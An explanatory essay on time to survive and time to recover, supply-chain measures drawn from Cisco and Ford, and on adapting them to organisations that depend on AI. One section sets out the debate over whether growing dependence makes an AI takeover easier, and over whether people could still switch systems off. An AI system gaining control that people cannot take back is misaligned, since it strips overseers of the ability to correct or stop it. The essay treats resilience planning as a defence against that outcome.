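# Time to Survive and Time to Recover as Measures of Society's Margin for Losing AI

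## What time to survive and time to recover mean, and why they matter for dependence on AI

Time to survive and time to recover are two measures of how well a system copes with losing something it depends on. Time to survive is the longest the system can keep its service at or above a stated minimum after the loss. Time to recover is how long it takes, counting from the loss, to fully restore or replace the missing part. Manufacturers have used both measures since the early 2010s to find weak points in their supply chains. The same measures could in principle apply to hospitals, banks or governments that come to rely on artificial intelligence (AI).

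### A hospital on generator power

Suppose a hospital loses grid power. Its generators have fuel for 96 hours, and the utility needs 72 hours to repair the line. The time to survive is 96 hours, the time to recover is 72 hours, and the difference of 24 hours is the *slack*. If the repair takes 120 hours instead, the slack is minus 24 hours, and intensive care loses power a day before the grid comes back unless a fuel truck arrives or the utility restores part of the supply first.

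The *component* is whatever we assume is lost, here grid power (supply chain papers call it a node). The *minimum tolerable service* is the least service people will accept before they judge the harm unacceptable. For a hospital, that probably means keeping intensive care, the emergency department and urgent surgery going, but not the laundry. *Fallback capacity* is the work that other means can do once the component is gone, here the load the generators can carry. A *buffer* is what the hospital can use up before harm starts. Fuel is a buffer, and so is a list of operations that can safely wait a week. The *performance impact* is the service lost while the grid is down, such as cancelled operations.

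Figures from Los Angeles County show why it helps to distinguish buffers from fallback capacity. According to the county's undated *Emergency Power System Assessment and Benchmarking Worksheet for Hospitals*, its hospitals can run their generators for about 100 hours on average with full tanks. The federal government considers 96 hours ideal, but fourteen of the hospitals have less than 40, and two of those have less than 20. Those figures describe buffers. The fallback is generator power, which varies even more, from 0.44 to 57.25 kilowatts per licensed bed. A hospital at the bottom of that range may be unable to power its essential departments, so its time to survive could be close to zero even with full tanks. A hospital whose fallback meets the minimum without drawing on any stock could carry on indefinitely.

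These runtimes also hold only if the generators start and keep running. The average generator in the county's census was 24.6 years old, and the suggested useful life is 30 years. A time to survive calculated from fuel alone is therefore better read as an upper limit.

To get through a 120-hour repair without outside help, the hospital needs 120 hours of fuel at the essential load, which is its *required buffer*. Past outages give only limited evidence of how long it could last. If the grid returns after ten hours and the generators ran throughout, the hospital knows only that its time to survive is more than ten hours, a result statisticians call a *censored observation*.

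Time to survive also depends on a judgment about what counts as the minimum. Two people who agree on every fact about the tanks can still arrive at different times to survive, because one would close the outpatient clinics on the first day and the other would not.

### From Cisco to Ford

Time to recover is the older of the two measures. *Identifying Risks and Mitigating Disruptions in the Automotive Supply Chain* (Simchi-Levi, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015) cites Miklovic and Witty's 2010 case study of Cisco, the networking equipment maker, for the term. Cisco had set up a supply chain risk team in 2006. The team's manager, Lance Solomon, described the method in *Driving Value Chain Resiliency Through Analytics* (2010), an article for INFORMS, the professional society for operations research. Cisco depended on nearly 1,000 partners at roughly 2,500 locations. It asked them for business continuity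 plans and collected a time to recover for every site, regardless of the cause of disruption. If a single-source site's recovery time exceeded Cisco's goal, the team typically qualified a second source or held more inventory.

Cisco's definition of time to recover differed slightly from the modern one. According to an undated page from the Supply Chain Risk Leadership Council (SCRLC), it was the number of weeks needed to restore 100% of output after a site became unusable, whether by rebuilding or by moving the work elsewhere. Inventory stored at least 50 miles from the site could reduce the figure. A factory that needed ten weeks to rebuild and had four weeks of stock in a distant warehouse would therefore count as six weeks. This single number is convenient for ranking sites, but it combines how fast the supplier recovers with how long the customer can wait.

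In early 2012 David Simchi-Levi of MIT announced a Risk Exposure Index built on time to recover. Companies had mostly ranked risks by likelihood and severity, which works badly for events whose likelihood nobody can estimate. Gilmore (2012) reported in *Supply Chain: Risky Business?* that the index estimates what it would cost a company to lose each part of its supply chain for as long as that part takes to recover. One reader, John J. Brown, objected within days that the recovery time "can be subjective", because it depends on how bad the damage is and how quickly materials and labour become available.

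Ford had a recent reason to be interested. During the 2011 floods in Thailand, trouble at one of its second-tier suppliers (a supplier to Ford's own suppliers) led the company to idle global production of one of its most profitable product lines. According to a United Nations background paper, which MIT News summarized in *Researcher's Risk Exposure Index (REI) used by the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction* (2014), Nissan took 29 days to resume operations, Toyota took 42, and Honda, whose factory was under water, took 174. Yet Toyota lost 240,000 cars and Honda 150,000. The comparison is rough because Toyota is the larger producer, but a short recovery did not guarantee a small loss. Nissan, which lost 33,000 cars, had more diverse suppliers and more inventory.

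Simchi-Levi and colleagues credit time to survive, a later addition, to a 2013 working paper. They define it as the longest the system can function without any performance loss after losing a node. This sets the minimum at full service, a stricter standard than the hospital's. They added it because accurate recovery times were often unavailable and suppliers might be too optimistic about their own, which is close to Brown's objection. Time to survive let Ford find out where that optimism mattered. Even a large error in a supplier's stated recovery time would do little harm if Ford could last far longer than that, but if it could last only a few days, it needed a detailed conversation with the supplier.

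I would expect the same asymmetry with AI.

A hospital can test how long its staff can manage without a model, but it largely has to rely on the provider's estimate of when the model will be back.

### From one company to a whole society

A shortage of parts reduces a carmaker's sales, but a national shortage of a medicine may kill people, and no single company is responsible for preventing it. In April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, David and Edith Simchi-Levi published a proposal in Harvard Business Review called "We Need a Stress Test for Critical Supply Chains". They modeled it on the bank stress tests that the United States and the European Union introduced after the 2008 financial crisis, in which a regulator checks whether each bank could withstand a hypothetical severe shock.

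Supply Chain Digest's *Stress Testing Supply Chains Key to Building Resilience* (2020) describes how a stress test for supply chains would work. Governments would first decide which industries are essential, most obviously medicines, medical supplies and food. Companies in those industries would map their suppliers, factories and distributors, then estimate both times for each site under different scenarios. Where time to recover exceeds time to survive, supply will fall short of demand unless there is a backup plan. Remedies could include extra suppliers, extra manufacturing capacity and buffer stocks. The Simchi-Levis were wary of the popular proposal to bring production home, which would take considerable money and time. They argued that nobody could make such decisions well without first knowing where the vulnerabilities were.

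David Simchi-Levi repeated the call a year later in an article for INFORMS, *Data science, operations research and analytics play a central role* (2021), and offered a forecast as evidence that the approach works at this scale. On February 28, 2020, he and Pierre Haren, a technology executive, had predicted that the pandemic would force thousands of factories in the United States and Europe to slow down or close in mid-March. They had estimated when typical companies would run out of inventory, which amounts to a rough time to survive for much of Western manufacturing. News outlets reported shutdowns in the week of March 16. Forced closures and collapsing demand were also stopping factories that spring, so the forecast's impressive timing is weaker evidence than it looks.

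The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, gives the idea some official support. Its *Public-private cooperation tools* suggests that governments could develop stress tests for companies that provide critical goods and services, though it does not use time to survive or time to recover. Applying these measures beyond a single firm raises a problem that Simchi-Levi and colleagues had already noticed at Ford. When a supplier fails, many of its customers may lose supply and turn to the same backups at once.

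### The dispute over dependence on AI

The two times matter for AI because they bear on a dispute about whether dependence makes an AI takeover easier, meaning a situation in which AI systems gain control and people cannot take it back. *Takeover Not Required*, a single-author essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that it does. People hand important systems to AI because it works, each new model soon becomes "too crucial to abandon", and unplugging it becomes more and more disruptive. The opposing view is that societies adapt when they lose something, or correct course before the loss becomes unbearable. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises a version of this view by asking whether people could respond to such problems as they emerge. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts part of each view. An organization may keep the legal authority and physical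 access to switch a system off and still find it very hard to do so because it has no workable alternative, but independent fallback systems, retained human expertise and tested procedures can make it easier.

Both positions include claims about time, though their proponents rarely put numbers on them. The MIRI essay concedes that some institutions would not notice right away if all AI went offline tomorrow, but adds that this is less true than it was two years earlier. In the terms used here, those institutions' time to survive is still fairly long but shrinking. The argument from adaptation holds only if people can restore or replace what they have lost before service falls below the minimum. For that, slack must be positive, or people must be able to make it positive in time.

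Germany's loss of Russian gas shows why time to survive and time to recover matter. *Strategies to secure America's supply chains* notes that the head of the chemical company BASF had warned that cutting ties with Russia would destroy the entire German economy. Russia closed the Nord Stream 1 pipeline anyway in August 2022, and the German economy did not collapse. This suggests that economies can adapt, and that an industry's claims about its own dependence shouldn't be taken at face value. But the experience of a sector that had weeks to adjust is a poor guide to what would happen in one that had only hours. How far the lesson applies to AI therefore depends on how long stored gas and reduced consumption could cover the gap, compared with how long new supplies took to arrive.

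### What exists for AI so far

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a time to survive or a time to recover for a sector that depends on AI. Applying these measures to AI is therefore still a proposal, though it is built from established parts. The definitions and calculations come from work on supply chains, and some useful data come from financial regulation and records of AI outages.

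The nearest existing framework is in finance. British regulators require financial firms to set an "impact tolerance" for each important service, meaning the most disruption that is tolerable, and to stay within it under severe but plausible scenarios. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) proposes extending this to AI by sorting a firm's AI systems by how critical they are and how easily the firm could replace them. An impact tolerance limits how long an interruption may last, but it does not measure how long the service would keep running before the interruption begins. For instance, a bank might tolerate two days without payments but not know whether payments would stop an hour or a month after it lost the model that screens them for fraud.

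Shelby also points out that the loss of an AI model can be harder to notice than the hospital's power cut. The model can go on answering promptly while its answers get worse, so it may be unclear when the component was lost and when the clock should start.

*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) reports measured recovery times for the AI service itself, but not for the sectors that use it. In April 2025, a quarter of the incidents studied took longer than about 32 hours to mitigate. In May, a quarter took longer than about 49 hours. A loss can also come from outside the provider. Perez (2026) recounts in *The Law of Stop* that the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic on June 12, 2026, to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone and did not fully restore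 them until July 1, 19 days after the order.

Recovery could take much longer if the replacement has to be people who no longer know how to do the work. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) models this case. Recovery takes 28 time units when a fair amount of capacity to relearn remains, and almost 78 when an institution has lost nearly all of it. The units are abstract, so a hospital cannot use the model to decide whether to plan for months or for decades. The model does suggest that retained skill affects time to recover as well as time to survive, because staff who still practise the work can take over sooner and teach the others.

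## How the two times are calculated for a supply chain

Simchi-Levi and colleagues begin with a map of Ford's supply chain. Each node is a part or a manufacturing process at one site, and the links show which parts go into which other parts and finally into which vehicles. A computer removes one node for the length of its time to recover and calculates the smallest loss Ford could achieve by moving stock around, buying from other suppliers and choosing which plants to idle. That loss is the node's performance impact, which Ford can measure in vehicles, sales or profit. The computer then puts the node back and removes the next one.

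As at Cisco, nobody has to specify the cause of a disruption, because the damage often depends on how long a site is out, and Ford would respond to a fire much as it would to a flood. Leaving out causes also saves time. Ford's managers estimated that a traditional risk analysis of its more than 4,000 direct supplier sites would take two or three years, by which time it would be out of date.

### Lost sales during the recovery

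The search for the smallest loss is a *linear program*: a problem of minimizing or maximizing a weighted sum when all the limits are weighted sums too. Computers solve these quickly, which mattered because Ford wanted to examine tens of thousands of possible disruptions. The simplest version covers only the last tier of production, the plants that make the finished products. For one disruption, it looks like this:

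| In symbols | In words |
| --- | --- |
| minimize Σⱼ fⱼlⱼ | Make the total cost of lost sales as small as possible. |
| Σᵢ yᵢⱼ + lⱼ ≥ dⱼt − sⱼ for each product j | Production and lost sales together account for all the demand that stock does not cover. |
| Σⱼ yᵢⱼ ≤ cᵢt for each surviving plant i | No plant makes more than its capacity allows. |
| yᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and lⱼ ≥ 0 | Production and lost sales cannot be negative. |

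Here t is the time to recover. For each product j, dⱼ is the weekly demand, sⱼ is the stock on hand and fⱼ is the cost of one lost sale, such as the profit margin. The weekly capacity of plant i is cᵢ. The firm chooses yᵢⱼ, the amount of product j to make at plant i over the whole recovery, and loses lⱼ sales of that product as a result. The sums include only plants that are still running and able to make the product.

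Suppose a firm makes one product at two plants. Customers want 100 units a week, and the firm has 120 units in stock. A fire closes one plant for six weeks, and the other can make 50 units a week. Over the six weeks, customers want 600 units. The open plant makes 300 and the stock covers another 120, so the firm loses 180 sales. To lose none, it would have needed 300 units in stock, which is its required buffer.

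The full model follows parts through several tiers of suppliers. A plant can build only as many engines as its scarcest part allows, no site can ship more than its stock plus what it makes, and the removed node makes nothing. Identical bolts from two suppliers count as the same part, so either supplier can fill in for the other. Ford can also use the simple version for a supplier further up the chain by closing every final-tier node that depends on it. This may overstate the loss, because Ford might be able to reroute the parts.

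### From lost sales to time to survive

Two changes turn this program into one for time to survive. Lost sales are no longer allowed, so lⱼ disappears, and t becomes the quantity to maximize instead of a number that someone supplies. Simchi-Levi and colleagues write the program out for several tiers. With a single tier it reduces to:

| In symbols | In words |
| --- | --- |
| maximize t | Last as long as possible. |
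| Σᵢ yᵢⱼ ≥ dⱼt − sⱼ for each product j | Production covers all the demand that stock does not. |
| Σⱼ yᵢⱼ ≤ cᵢt for each surviving plant i | No plant makes more than its capacity allows. |
| yᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and t ≥ 0 | Production and time cannot be negative. |

Running the lost-sales program again and again with longer recovery times, until a loss appears, would give the same answer more slowly.

In the example, the surviving plant makes 50t units in t weeks and customers want 100t, of which stock covers 120. The firm can therefore last until 50t = 100t − 120, which gives

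t = 120 / (100 − 50) = 2.4 weeks.

With one product, time to survive is the stock divided by the gap between demand and surviving capacity. If recovery takes six weeks, the slack is minus 3.6 weeks. At 50 lost sales a week, the total loss is 180 sales, the same as before.

Doubling the stock doubles the time to survive, to 4.8 weeks. Adding capacity can increase it much more, as the middle column below shows. The last column repeats the calculation with demand 5% higher than the firm expected.

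| Surviving capacity per week | Time to survive, demand 100 | Time to survive, demand 105 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 2.4 weeks | 2.2 weeks |
| 80 | 6 weeks | 4.8 weeks |
| 90 | 12 weeks | 8 weeks |
| 95 | 24 weeks | 12 weeks |
| 99 | 120 weeks | 20 weeks |
| 100 | no limit | 24 weeks |

Stock only has to cover the gap between demand and capacity. At a capacity of 80 units a week, the firm draws 20 units a week from the warehouse, so 120 units last six weeks, just long enough to cover the recovery. At a capacity of 99, it draws one unit a week. Once capacity equals demand, the firm draws no stock, so the program has no largest t.

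The same arithmetic makes long survival times sensitive to small errors. If demand turns out 5% higher, a firm that can make 50 units a week loses only about a day and a half of survival time, while a firm that can make 99 loses 100 weeks. An estimate of two years may therefore depend on a capacity figure that nobody knows to within 5%.

### Where a supplier's optimism matters

Ford got its recovery times from past experience and by surveying buyers and suppliers. In the Conference Board's *Find the Weak Link in Your Supply Chain* (2015), Simchi-Levi says that suppliers tended to give times that were too short because they knew a manufacturer would not accept a long one. Baudin (2020), writing as a manufacturing consultant, gives a similar explanation in *From Pandemic Disruption To Global Supply Chain Recovery*. A supplier's managers know they are more likely to keep the contract if they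 can recover in two weeks than in six months, so they quote the shortest time that is physically possible and count on being forgiven later if they miss it. Neither author measures how much suppliers usually understate the time.

In the factory example, suppose the burned plant belongs to a supplier who promises to recover in two weeks. The firm can survive for 2.4 weeks, so it appears to be safe. But if the supplier is 30% late, the firm loses ten sales, and if recovery takes six weeks, it loses 180. If the surviving plant could make 80 units a week instead of 50, the supplier could take six weeks, three times as long as promised, before the firm lost any sales.

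Ford could decide which suppliers to question by comparing each time to survive with a threshold, such as the stated recovery time plus a safety allowance. Simchi-Levi calls a supply chain robust if every node's time to survive exceeds its time to recover, and suggests placing stock to make this so. Schneider Electric, which makes electrical equipment, added inventory where slow shipping had pushed time to recover above time to survive, according to MIT News' *Companies use MIT research to identify and respond to supply chain risks* (2022).

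The comparison can also justify holding less stock. The time to survive was more than 50 weeks for some of Ford's suppliers, and Simchi-Levi argues that halving the stock of their parts would barely affect Ford's ability to cope. That is reasonable if recovery takes a month or two, but each cut makes Ford rely more on the stated recovery time, which it had reason to distrust.

### What Ford found

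Simchi-Levi and colleagues examined 4,534 sites that support Ford's North American assembly plants. At 2,773 of them (61%), Ford would have lost no vehicles from a disruption lasting the full recovery time, so the slack was zero or positive. A disruption would have had a very low impact at 805 of the remaining sites, a low impact at 142, medium at 252, high at 154 and very high at 408 (9% of all sites). Many suppliers had a time to survive of less than a week.

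These counts leave 1,761 sites with some impact, but the text of the same paper gives 2,600 without explaining the difference. The figures could come from different runs of the model, since exposure changes with stock levels. The lower figure is safer to use because its categories add up to the total. The paper uses the higher figure to claim that the model found 1,500 exposed sites that Ford had not been monitoring. In conference slides, Simchi-Levi and colleagues explain that Ford had previously monitored 1,500 other sites, of which 1,100 were among the 2,600 and about 400 turned out to be low risk.

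The profit Ford could lose from a disruption at a site was unrelated to how much it spent there. Some of the largest exposures came from cheap, standard parts, although makers of expensive components such as seats and instrument panels were obvious candidates for attention. Simchi-Levi told MIT News that the biggest risks tended to come from tiny suppliers of components costing about ten cents. One sensor came from only two sites in the world, and Ford's buyers had given it little attention because it cost so little. Simchi-Levi also said the data did not support the idea that moving suppliers closer to home makes a supply chain more resilient.

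Cheap parts whose loss would have a large impact are also the hardest to protect. Ford is too small a customer to make the supplier open a second site, a few low-cost manufacturers may dominate the market, and holding more stock conflicts with lean production. Redesigning products around standard components might help, because Ford would then buy more from each supplier and have more influence over it.

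To compare sites, the model can convert each performance impact into a *risk-exposure index* by dividing it by the largest impact in the analysis. In the slides' example, the worst disruption costs $2.5 billion and scores 1.0, while one that costs $400 million scores 0.16. The index is useful for deciding which site to deal with first, but less useful for judging whether a firm is getting safer, because each score depends on the largest impact. If Ford eliminated the $2.5 billion exposure and the next largest was $1.5 billion, the $400 million site's score would rise from 0.16 to 0.27 even though nothing about the site had changed.

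The index also depends on someone choosing which nodes to remove, usually one at a time, though the model can remove several together. *Structural Measures of Resilience for Supply Chains* (2023) instead models random node failures and examines what failure rate a network can sustain before production collapses. It connects the two approaches through *duality*, a property of linear programs that gives the value of loosening each limit. In the factory example with a six-week recovery, one more unit in stock saves one sale, while one more unit of weekly capacity saves six. This connection lets managers interpret a site's index as a consequence of its position in the network, not just as the output of one simulation.

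Ford's procurement staff checked the model's output, found it useful and kept running the model as stock levels changed. But the paper does not compare predicted losses with losses from a real disruption, and it disguises Ford's data. The finding that disruption at 2,773 sites would have no impact also depends on stated recovery times, so some of those sites may look safe only because a supplier underestimated how long it would take to recover.

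### When nobody knows how long recovery will take

After a real disruption, the firm may not know the recovery time even roughly. Damaged tooling may take longer to fix than a faulty process, and it can take a while to find out which of them caused the stoppage. This makes it hard to choose a response, because the best one for a short stoppage can be a bad one if the stoppage turns out to be long.

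Suppose that, of the 100 units customers want each week, 60 are trucks that earn $5,000 each and 40 are sedans that earn $1,000. The stock has the same mix, 72 trucks and 48 sedans, and the surviving plant can make either. Under a balanced plan it makes 30 trucks and 20 sedans a week. Under a trucks-first plan it makes 48 trucks and two sedans. If the firm sticks to its plan throughout, it loses the following profit:

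| Plan | Recovery takes 2.4 weeks | Recovery takes 6 weeks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced | $0 | $612,000 |
| Trucks first | $43,200 | $180,000 |

The balanced plan keeps every customer supplied for as long as possible, which gives the time to survive of 2.4 weeks. But if recovery takes six weeks, this plan is much worse than the other plan, because the firm runs out of trucks, its most profitable product.

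Simchi-Levi and colleagues offer an algorithm for this situation. Managers list the recovery times they think possible and rank them by importance. The algorithm finds the plans that do best for the top-ranked time, then keeps only those that do best for the next, and so on. Any remaining plan is *Pareto efficient*, meaning no other plan does at least as well for every time on the list and better for at least one.

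That is a fairly weak guarantee. When a single plan is best for every recovery time, the algorithm finds it. In the truck example, each recovery time has only one best plan, so there are no ties to break. A firm that ranks six weeks first therefore gets the trucks-first plan, even if it thinks a short stoppage is far more likely.

### Falling demand, and the forecast of March 2020

When customers stop buying, goods already on order keep arriving and can fill a shop's warehouse. In *Identifying Risk Exposure in a Global Retail Supply Chain*, an MIT thesis co-supervised by Simchi-Levi, Xu (2021) therefore uses a second kind of time to survive, which is how long a firm can operate before it runs out of storage space. The buffer in this case is empty space instead of stock. If a warehouse has room for 300 more units, receives 100 a week and sells only 40, it fills up in 300/(100 − 40) = 5 weeks.

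Xu also defines time to recover in another way, as the weighted average lead time from the disrupted node to a distribution center. A retailer could probably calculate this from its own shipping records without relying on a supplier's promise. This definition seems better suited to an interrupted flow of goods than to a destroyed factory, because rebuilding a factory has little to do with shipping times. Xu then ranks nodes by a measure called *risk exposure time*, so the retailer can decide which vulnerabilities to deal with first.

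Simchi-Levi and Haren's February 2020 forecast used a much simpler calculation. Many Chinese suppliers had cut production sharply in late January. As Simchi-Levi explained in MIT News' *Supply chain outlook* (2020), shipping from Asia to North America or Europe takes about 30 days, so the last deliveries arrived at the end of February. Most manufacturers keep about two weeks of inventory, so the buffer of goods at sea and in warehouses would run out in mid-March, about six weeks after the stoppage.

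The mid-March closures cannot confirm this reasoning, because most major carmakers in the United States cited health and safety, and Honda also cited an expected fall in demand. For a better test, Meier and Pinto (2024), in *COVID-19 Supply Chain Disruptions*, compared 88 American industries, mostly in manufacturing, by the share of their input costs that went to goods from China before the pandemic. As the forecast's reasoning implied, output in the more exposed industries was not significantly different in February, but in March it fell 2% more in industries whose exposure was one standard deviation higher. In April the gap was 16%. Weak demand is an unlikely explanation, because prices rose faster in the more exposed industries.

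The shortages were therefore real, and Meier and Pinto think the delay probably reflects shipping times and possibly inventories, as the forecast had assumed. But differences in exposure to China explain only 11% to 14% of the variation in output growth between industries in March and April. The timing is also less exact than the headlines suggested. If shortages had hit at full strength in mid-March, the March effect should have been roughly half the April effect, but it was only an eighth. Many firms may have had more than two weeks of stock, or found ways to make their stock last longer.

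Chinese goods made up only 1.2% of these industries' input costs on average, with a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points. As with Ford's ten-cent parts, an input's share of spending was a poor guide to how much damage its loss could do.

### Assumptions that flatter the result

The model assumes that the firm knows the recovery time at once, finds the best plan and carries it out. In the truck example, a firm that keeps making its usual mix through a six-week recovery loses more than three times as much as the model would calculate. Real managers would probably lose less than that by changing course partway through, but they would still lose more than the calculated minimum. Time to survive is also a best case, since it is the longest the firm could last if it wasted nothing.

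In the model, rerouting costs nothing, whether it means switching a plant from sedans to trucks or sending parts to another factory. Simchi-Levi and colleagues defend this by arguing that such costs are often small compared with the losses from a major disruption. That is plausible for lost profit but less convincing for time to survive, where the delay matters more than the expense. If the surviving plant in the factory example needed a week to retool before it could make anything, the firm would use 100 of its 120 units in that week. The remaining 20 would last 0.4 weeks once the plant restarted, so the firm's time to survive would fall from 2.4 weeks to 1.4.

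Some simplifications make the firm look less safe than it is. Baudin objects that the model treats a supplier as either fully working or not working at all, when most would return gradually. If the burned plant's output rose steadily from zero to its normal 50 units a week over the six weeks, the firm would survive for 3.3 weeks instead of 2.4 and lose 30 sales instead of 180. Baudin also points out that stock lasts longer if the firm cuts its own output. The 120 units would last four weeks if the firm made 80 units a week instead of 100.

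Ignoring lead times has the opposite effect. The model leaves out the time that parts spend in processing, again because a major disruption supposedly lasts so much longer. In Baudin's example, a supplier recovers just as its customer runs out of stock, but the parts then spend 45 days at sea, so the customer's assembly line stops unless the customer pays for air freight. Recovery may also continue long after a factory reopens. In Purdue University's *Predicting the Path to Supply-Chain Recovery* (2026), Simchi-Levi describes work with Denso, a large supplier of car parts, which found that a ten-day stoppage at a plant making semiconductor wafers could lead to six to twelve months of recovery. Entering ten days as the time to recover, because the plant would reopen then, would understate it by a factor of at least 18.

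## Redefining the two times for a service that runs on AI

A carmaker that loses a supplier can keep building cars from the parts in its warehouse. An office that loses an AI model can't stockpile most of the model's work, because that work starts only when a case comes in. To calculate a time to survive for such an office, we have to decide what counts as stock, what counts as surviving capacity and how much demand the office must meet. In their analysis of Ford, Simchi-Levi and colleagues allowed no lost sales.

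### Work that can wait

The following example is invented. A public agency uses AI to decide 800 urgent applications for housing support a day, and it treats all 800 as its minimum tolerable service. Without AI, its staff could decide 500 a day using ordinary office software. The agency judges that up to 3,000 applications could wait without unacceptable harm. If it loses the AI, the backlog grows by 300 cases a day, so the time to survive is

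3,000 / (800 − 500) = 10 days.

The arithmetic is the same as for the factory, but the buffer is now work that can wait, and the fallback capacity is people and other software. In choosing the figure of 3,000, the agency has in effect decided that six days is the longest acceptable wait, because a new applicant behind 3,000 others waits that long if staff decide 500 cases a day in order of arrival.

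This buffer is unused room for more applications, like the empty warehouse space in Xu's retail example, rather than stock. If 2,000 applications were already waiting when the AI failed, there would be room for only 1,000 more, and the time to survive would be 3.3 days. An agency with a permanent backlog therefore has less margin than one would expect from its staffing.

Some work cannot wait, so its buffer is zero. The service then continues indefinitely if the fallback meets the minimum, and fails at once if it does not. *Formalization and quantitative metrics for functional stability of edge computing systems* (2026) describes a roadside unit that runs AI for passing vehicles. If the unit relies on a model in the cloud and loses its connection, its service falls below the minimum until the connection returns, which could take any length of time. The unit can maintain the minimum service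 during the outage if it can switch to a compressed model on its own hardware.

An organization can also store part of a service. Chopra and Lariviere, in *Using Service Inventory to Push Performance*, use the term "service inventory" for work that a firm does before the customer arrives, such as a lender's rules for approving loans. The agency could use its AI to write rules for simple cases and keep using them after losing the AI. The rules wouldn't run out with use as fuel does, so they count as fallback capacity. If the agency could settle 150 cases a day with them, the shortfall would halve and the time to survive would double to 20 days. But fixed rules work poorly in unusual circumstances, as Chopra and Lariviere point out, and someone would have to keep them up to date.

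In practice, both the minimum and the capacity can change from day to day. Let m(t) be the minimum on day t, c(t) the capacity that remains, and B the buffer. Time to survive is then the longest T for which

∫₀ᵀ max(m(t) − c(t), 0) dt ≤ B.

We add up the shortfall below the minimum from the moment of the loss. The service survives as long as this total stays within the buffer, and indefinitely if the total never exceeds it.

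Morrice, Anderson and Bharadwaj (2004), in *A Simulation Study to Assess the Efficacy of Linear Control Theory Models*, treat services such as mortgage lending and home health care in much the same way. In their model, the backlog grows by the work that comes in and shrinks by the work that staff complete, so a day of extra capacity can reduce it. The formula above ignores this reduction, which makes it slightly pessimistic when capacity rises above the minimum and then falls again. The omission makes no difference if capacity stays below the minimum until recovery.

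### One model, one provider, one cloud or all advanced AI

The agency's ten days apply to the loss of all advanced AI. Its survival and recovery times would differ if it lost less. The table uses invented figures and keeps the minimum at 800 cases a day and the buffer at 3,000.

| What the agency loses | What it can still use | Cases per day | Time to survive | Time to recover | Slack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
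| One model | Staff and another model from the same provider | 740 | 50 days | 2 days | 48 days |
| One provider | Staff and a second provider's model | 700 | 30 days | 10 days | 20 days |
| A shared cloud | Staff with paper files | 200 | 5 days | 1 day | 4 days |
| All advanced AI | Staff with ordinary software | 500 | 10 days | 30 days | −20 days |

The agency would fail soonest after losing the cloud, because the cloud also hosts its case files and ordinary software. But cloud outages tend to be short. A disruption at Amazon's Northern Virginia cloud region in October 2025 lasted 14.5 hours (Willison, 2025), and an outage of that length would add only about 360 cases to the agency's backlog. Losing all advanced AI would leave more of the agency's software working than losing the cloud would, but in this example it is the only loss with negative slack.

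Engineers can also define a component more narrowly than a model, for example as one group of servers. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* reports that moving traffic away from degraded servers shortened incidents, though it was the remedy in only 7 of 156 cases. A good record of recovery from server failures gives the agency very little evidence about what would happen if the provider withdrew the model.

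The level also affects what counts as a fallback. Shelby calls an AI system *substitutable* if the firm could adopt another model or provider with acceptable effort, *degradable* if it could revert to staff or simple rules within its impact tolerance, and *irreducible* if it has no viable fallback. A customer service assistant that can run on several models is substitutable when one model disappears, but if all advanced AI disappears, the firm needs staff who can answer the phones.

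Shelby's example of a shared provider shows why it isn't enough to examine one use of AI at a time. A firm might rely on the same provider for its customer service assistant, its internal productivity tools and the document analysis it uses to sign up new customers. Perhaps none of these is critical alone, but the firm would lose them all at once. A second provider helps only if it doesn't depend on the same cloud as the first, and the firm may not know whether it does.

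"All advanced AI" also needs a boundary. A bank's old rules for spotting suspicious payments would presumably survive the loss of all advanced AI, unless the bank had already scrapped them. For this level of loss, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* asks whether people could still take back the work they delegated to AI in practice, since they may have lost the knowledge, resources or organization to do so. If so, the time to recover has to include rebuilding whatever is missing.

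### How much the staff can really do

Shelby argues that a fallback is not a real control if the firm has documented it but not resourced it. Staff count as fallback capacity only if the firm still employs enough of them, they can do the work without AI, and they practise often enough to keep that ability. A firm may be tempted to shrink its contact center because the assistant works well, but this reduces the fallback even though the written plan stays the same. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (2025) suggests that fallback capacity is eroding if people's output with AI rises while their performance without it gets worse.

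Even a well-staffed fallback may not keep a constant pace. If the agency's staff started at 500 decisions a day but tired and made ten fewer each day, the backlog would reach 3,000 after 8.7 days instead of ten. Staff may also change their pace for reasons other than fatigue. *The Dynamics of a Judicial Service Supply Chain* describes a court system in which processing times depend partly on how large a backlog staff consider acceptable, and some staff may hold work back to avoid overwhelming the next stage. A short exercise could therefore give a figure that is too high or too low for a long outage.

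### Recovery that happens gradually

*Restraint-Induced Loss in Software-Intensive Enterprises* (2026) describes a fallback that provides a limited share of a service's normal capability until a substitute is ready and restores the rest. That seems reasonable for switching to another provider, but people who take over from AI are more likely to regain capacity gradually.

Suppose the agency retrains and hires staff, so that each day it can decide 10 more cases than the day before. After 30 days the staff can decide all 800 daily cases without the AI, so the time to recover is 30 days. The shortfall on day t is 300 − 10t cases, which adds up to a backlog of 300t − 5t² by that day. The backlog reaches 3,000 on about day 12.7. The gradual recovery gives the agency less than three extra days, and the agency still fails more than two weeks before the staff can handle the full daily caseload.

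The backlog would keep growing until day 30, when capacity finally matches the minimum. To get through the whole recovery, the agency needs a buffer of

300² / (2 × 10) = 4,500 cases.

On a graph, the shortfall forms a triangle 300 cases high and 30 days long, and the required buffer is the area of that triangle. Poulin and Kane (2021), in *Infrastructure Resilience Curves*, trace this "resilience triangle" to a 2003 paper by Bruneau and colleagues. The triangle represents a sudden loss followed by an immediate and roughly steady recovery.

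The triangle has half the area of a rectangle with the same height and length. So with steady recovery, the service survives if it could have lasted at least half the recovery time with no recovery. To see why, let g be the initial shortfall, D the recovery time, and B the buffer. The service needs a buffer of at least gD/2, and without recovery it would last for a time B/g. It survives when B ≥ gD/2, which is the same as B/g ≥ D/2.

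The agency therefore needs a survival time without recovery of 15 days, which requires room for 4,500 cases. Its slack would then be 15 − 30 = −15 days, but the service would not fail. Requiring the slack to be at least zero would mean finding room for 9,000 cases, twice as many as necessary. Negative slack means that the agency depends on service being partly restored before full recovery, and that may or may not be safe to assume.

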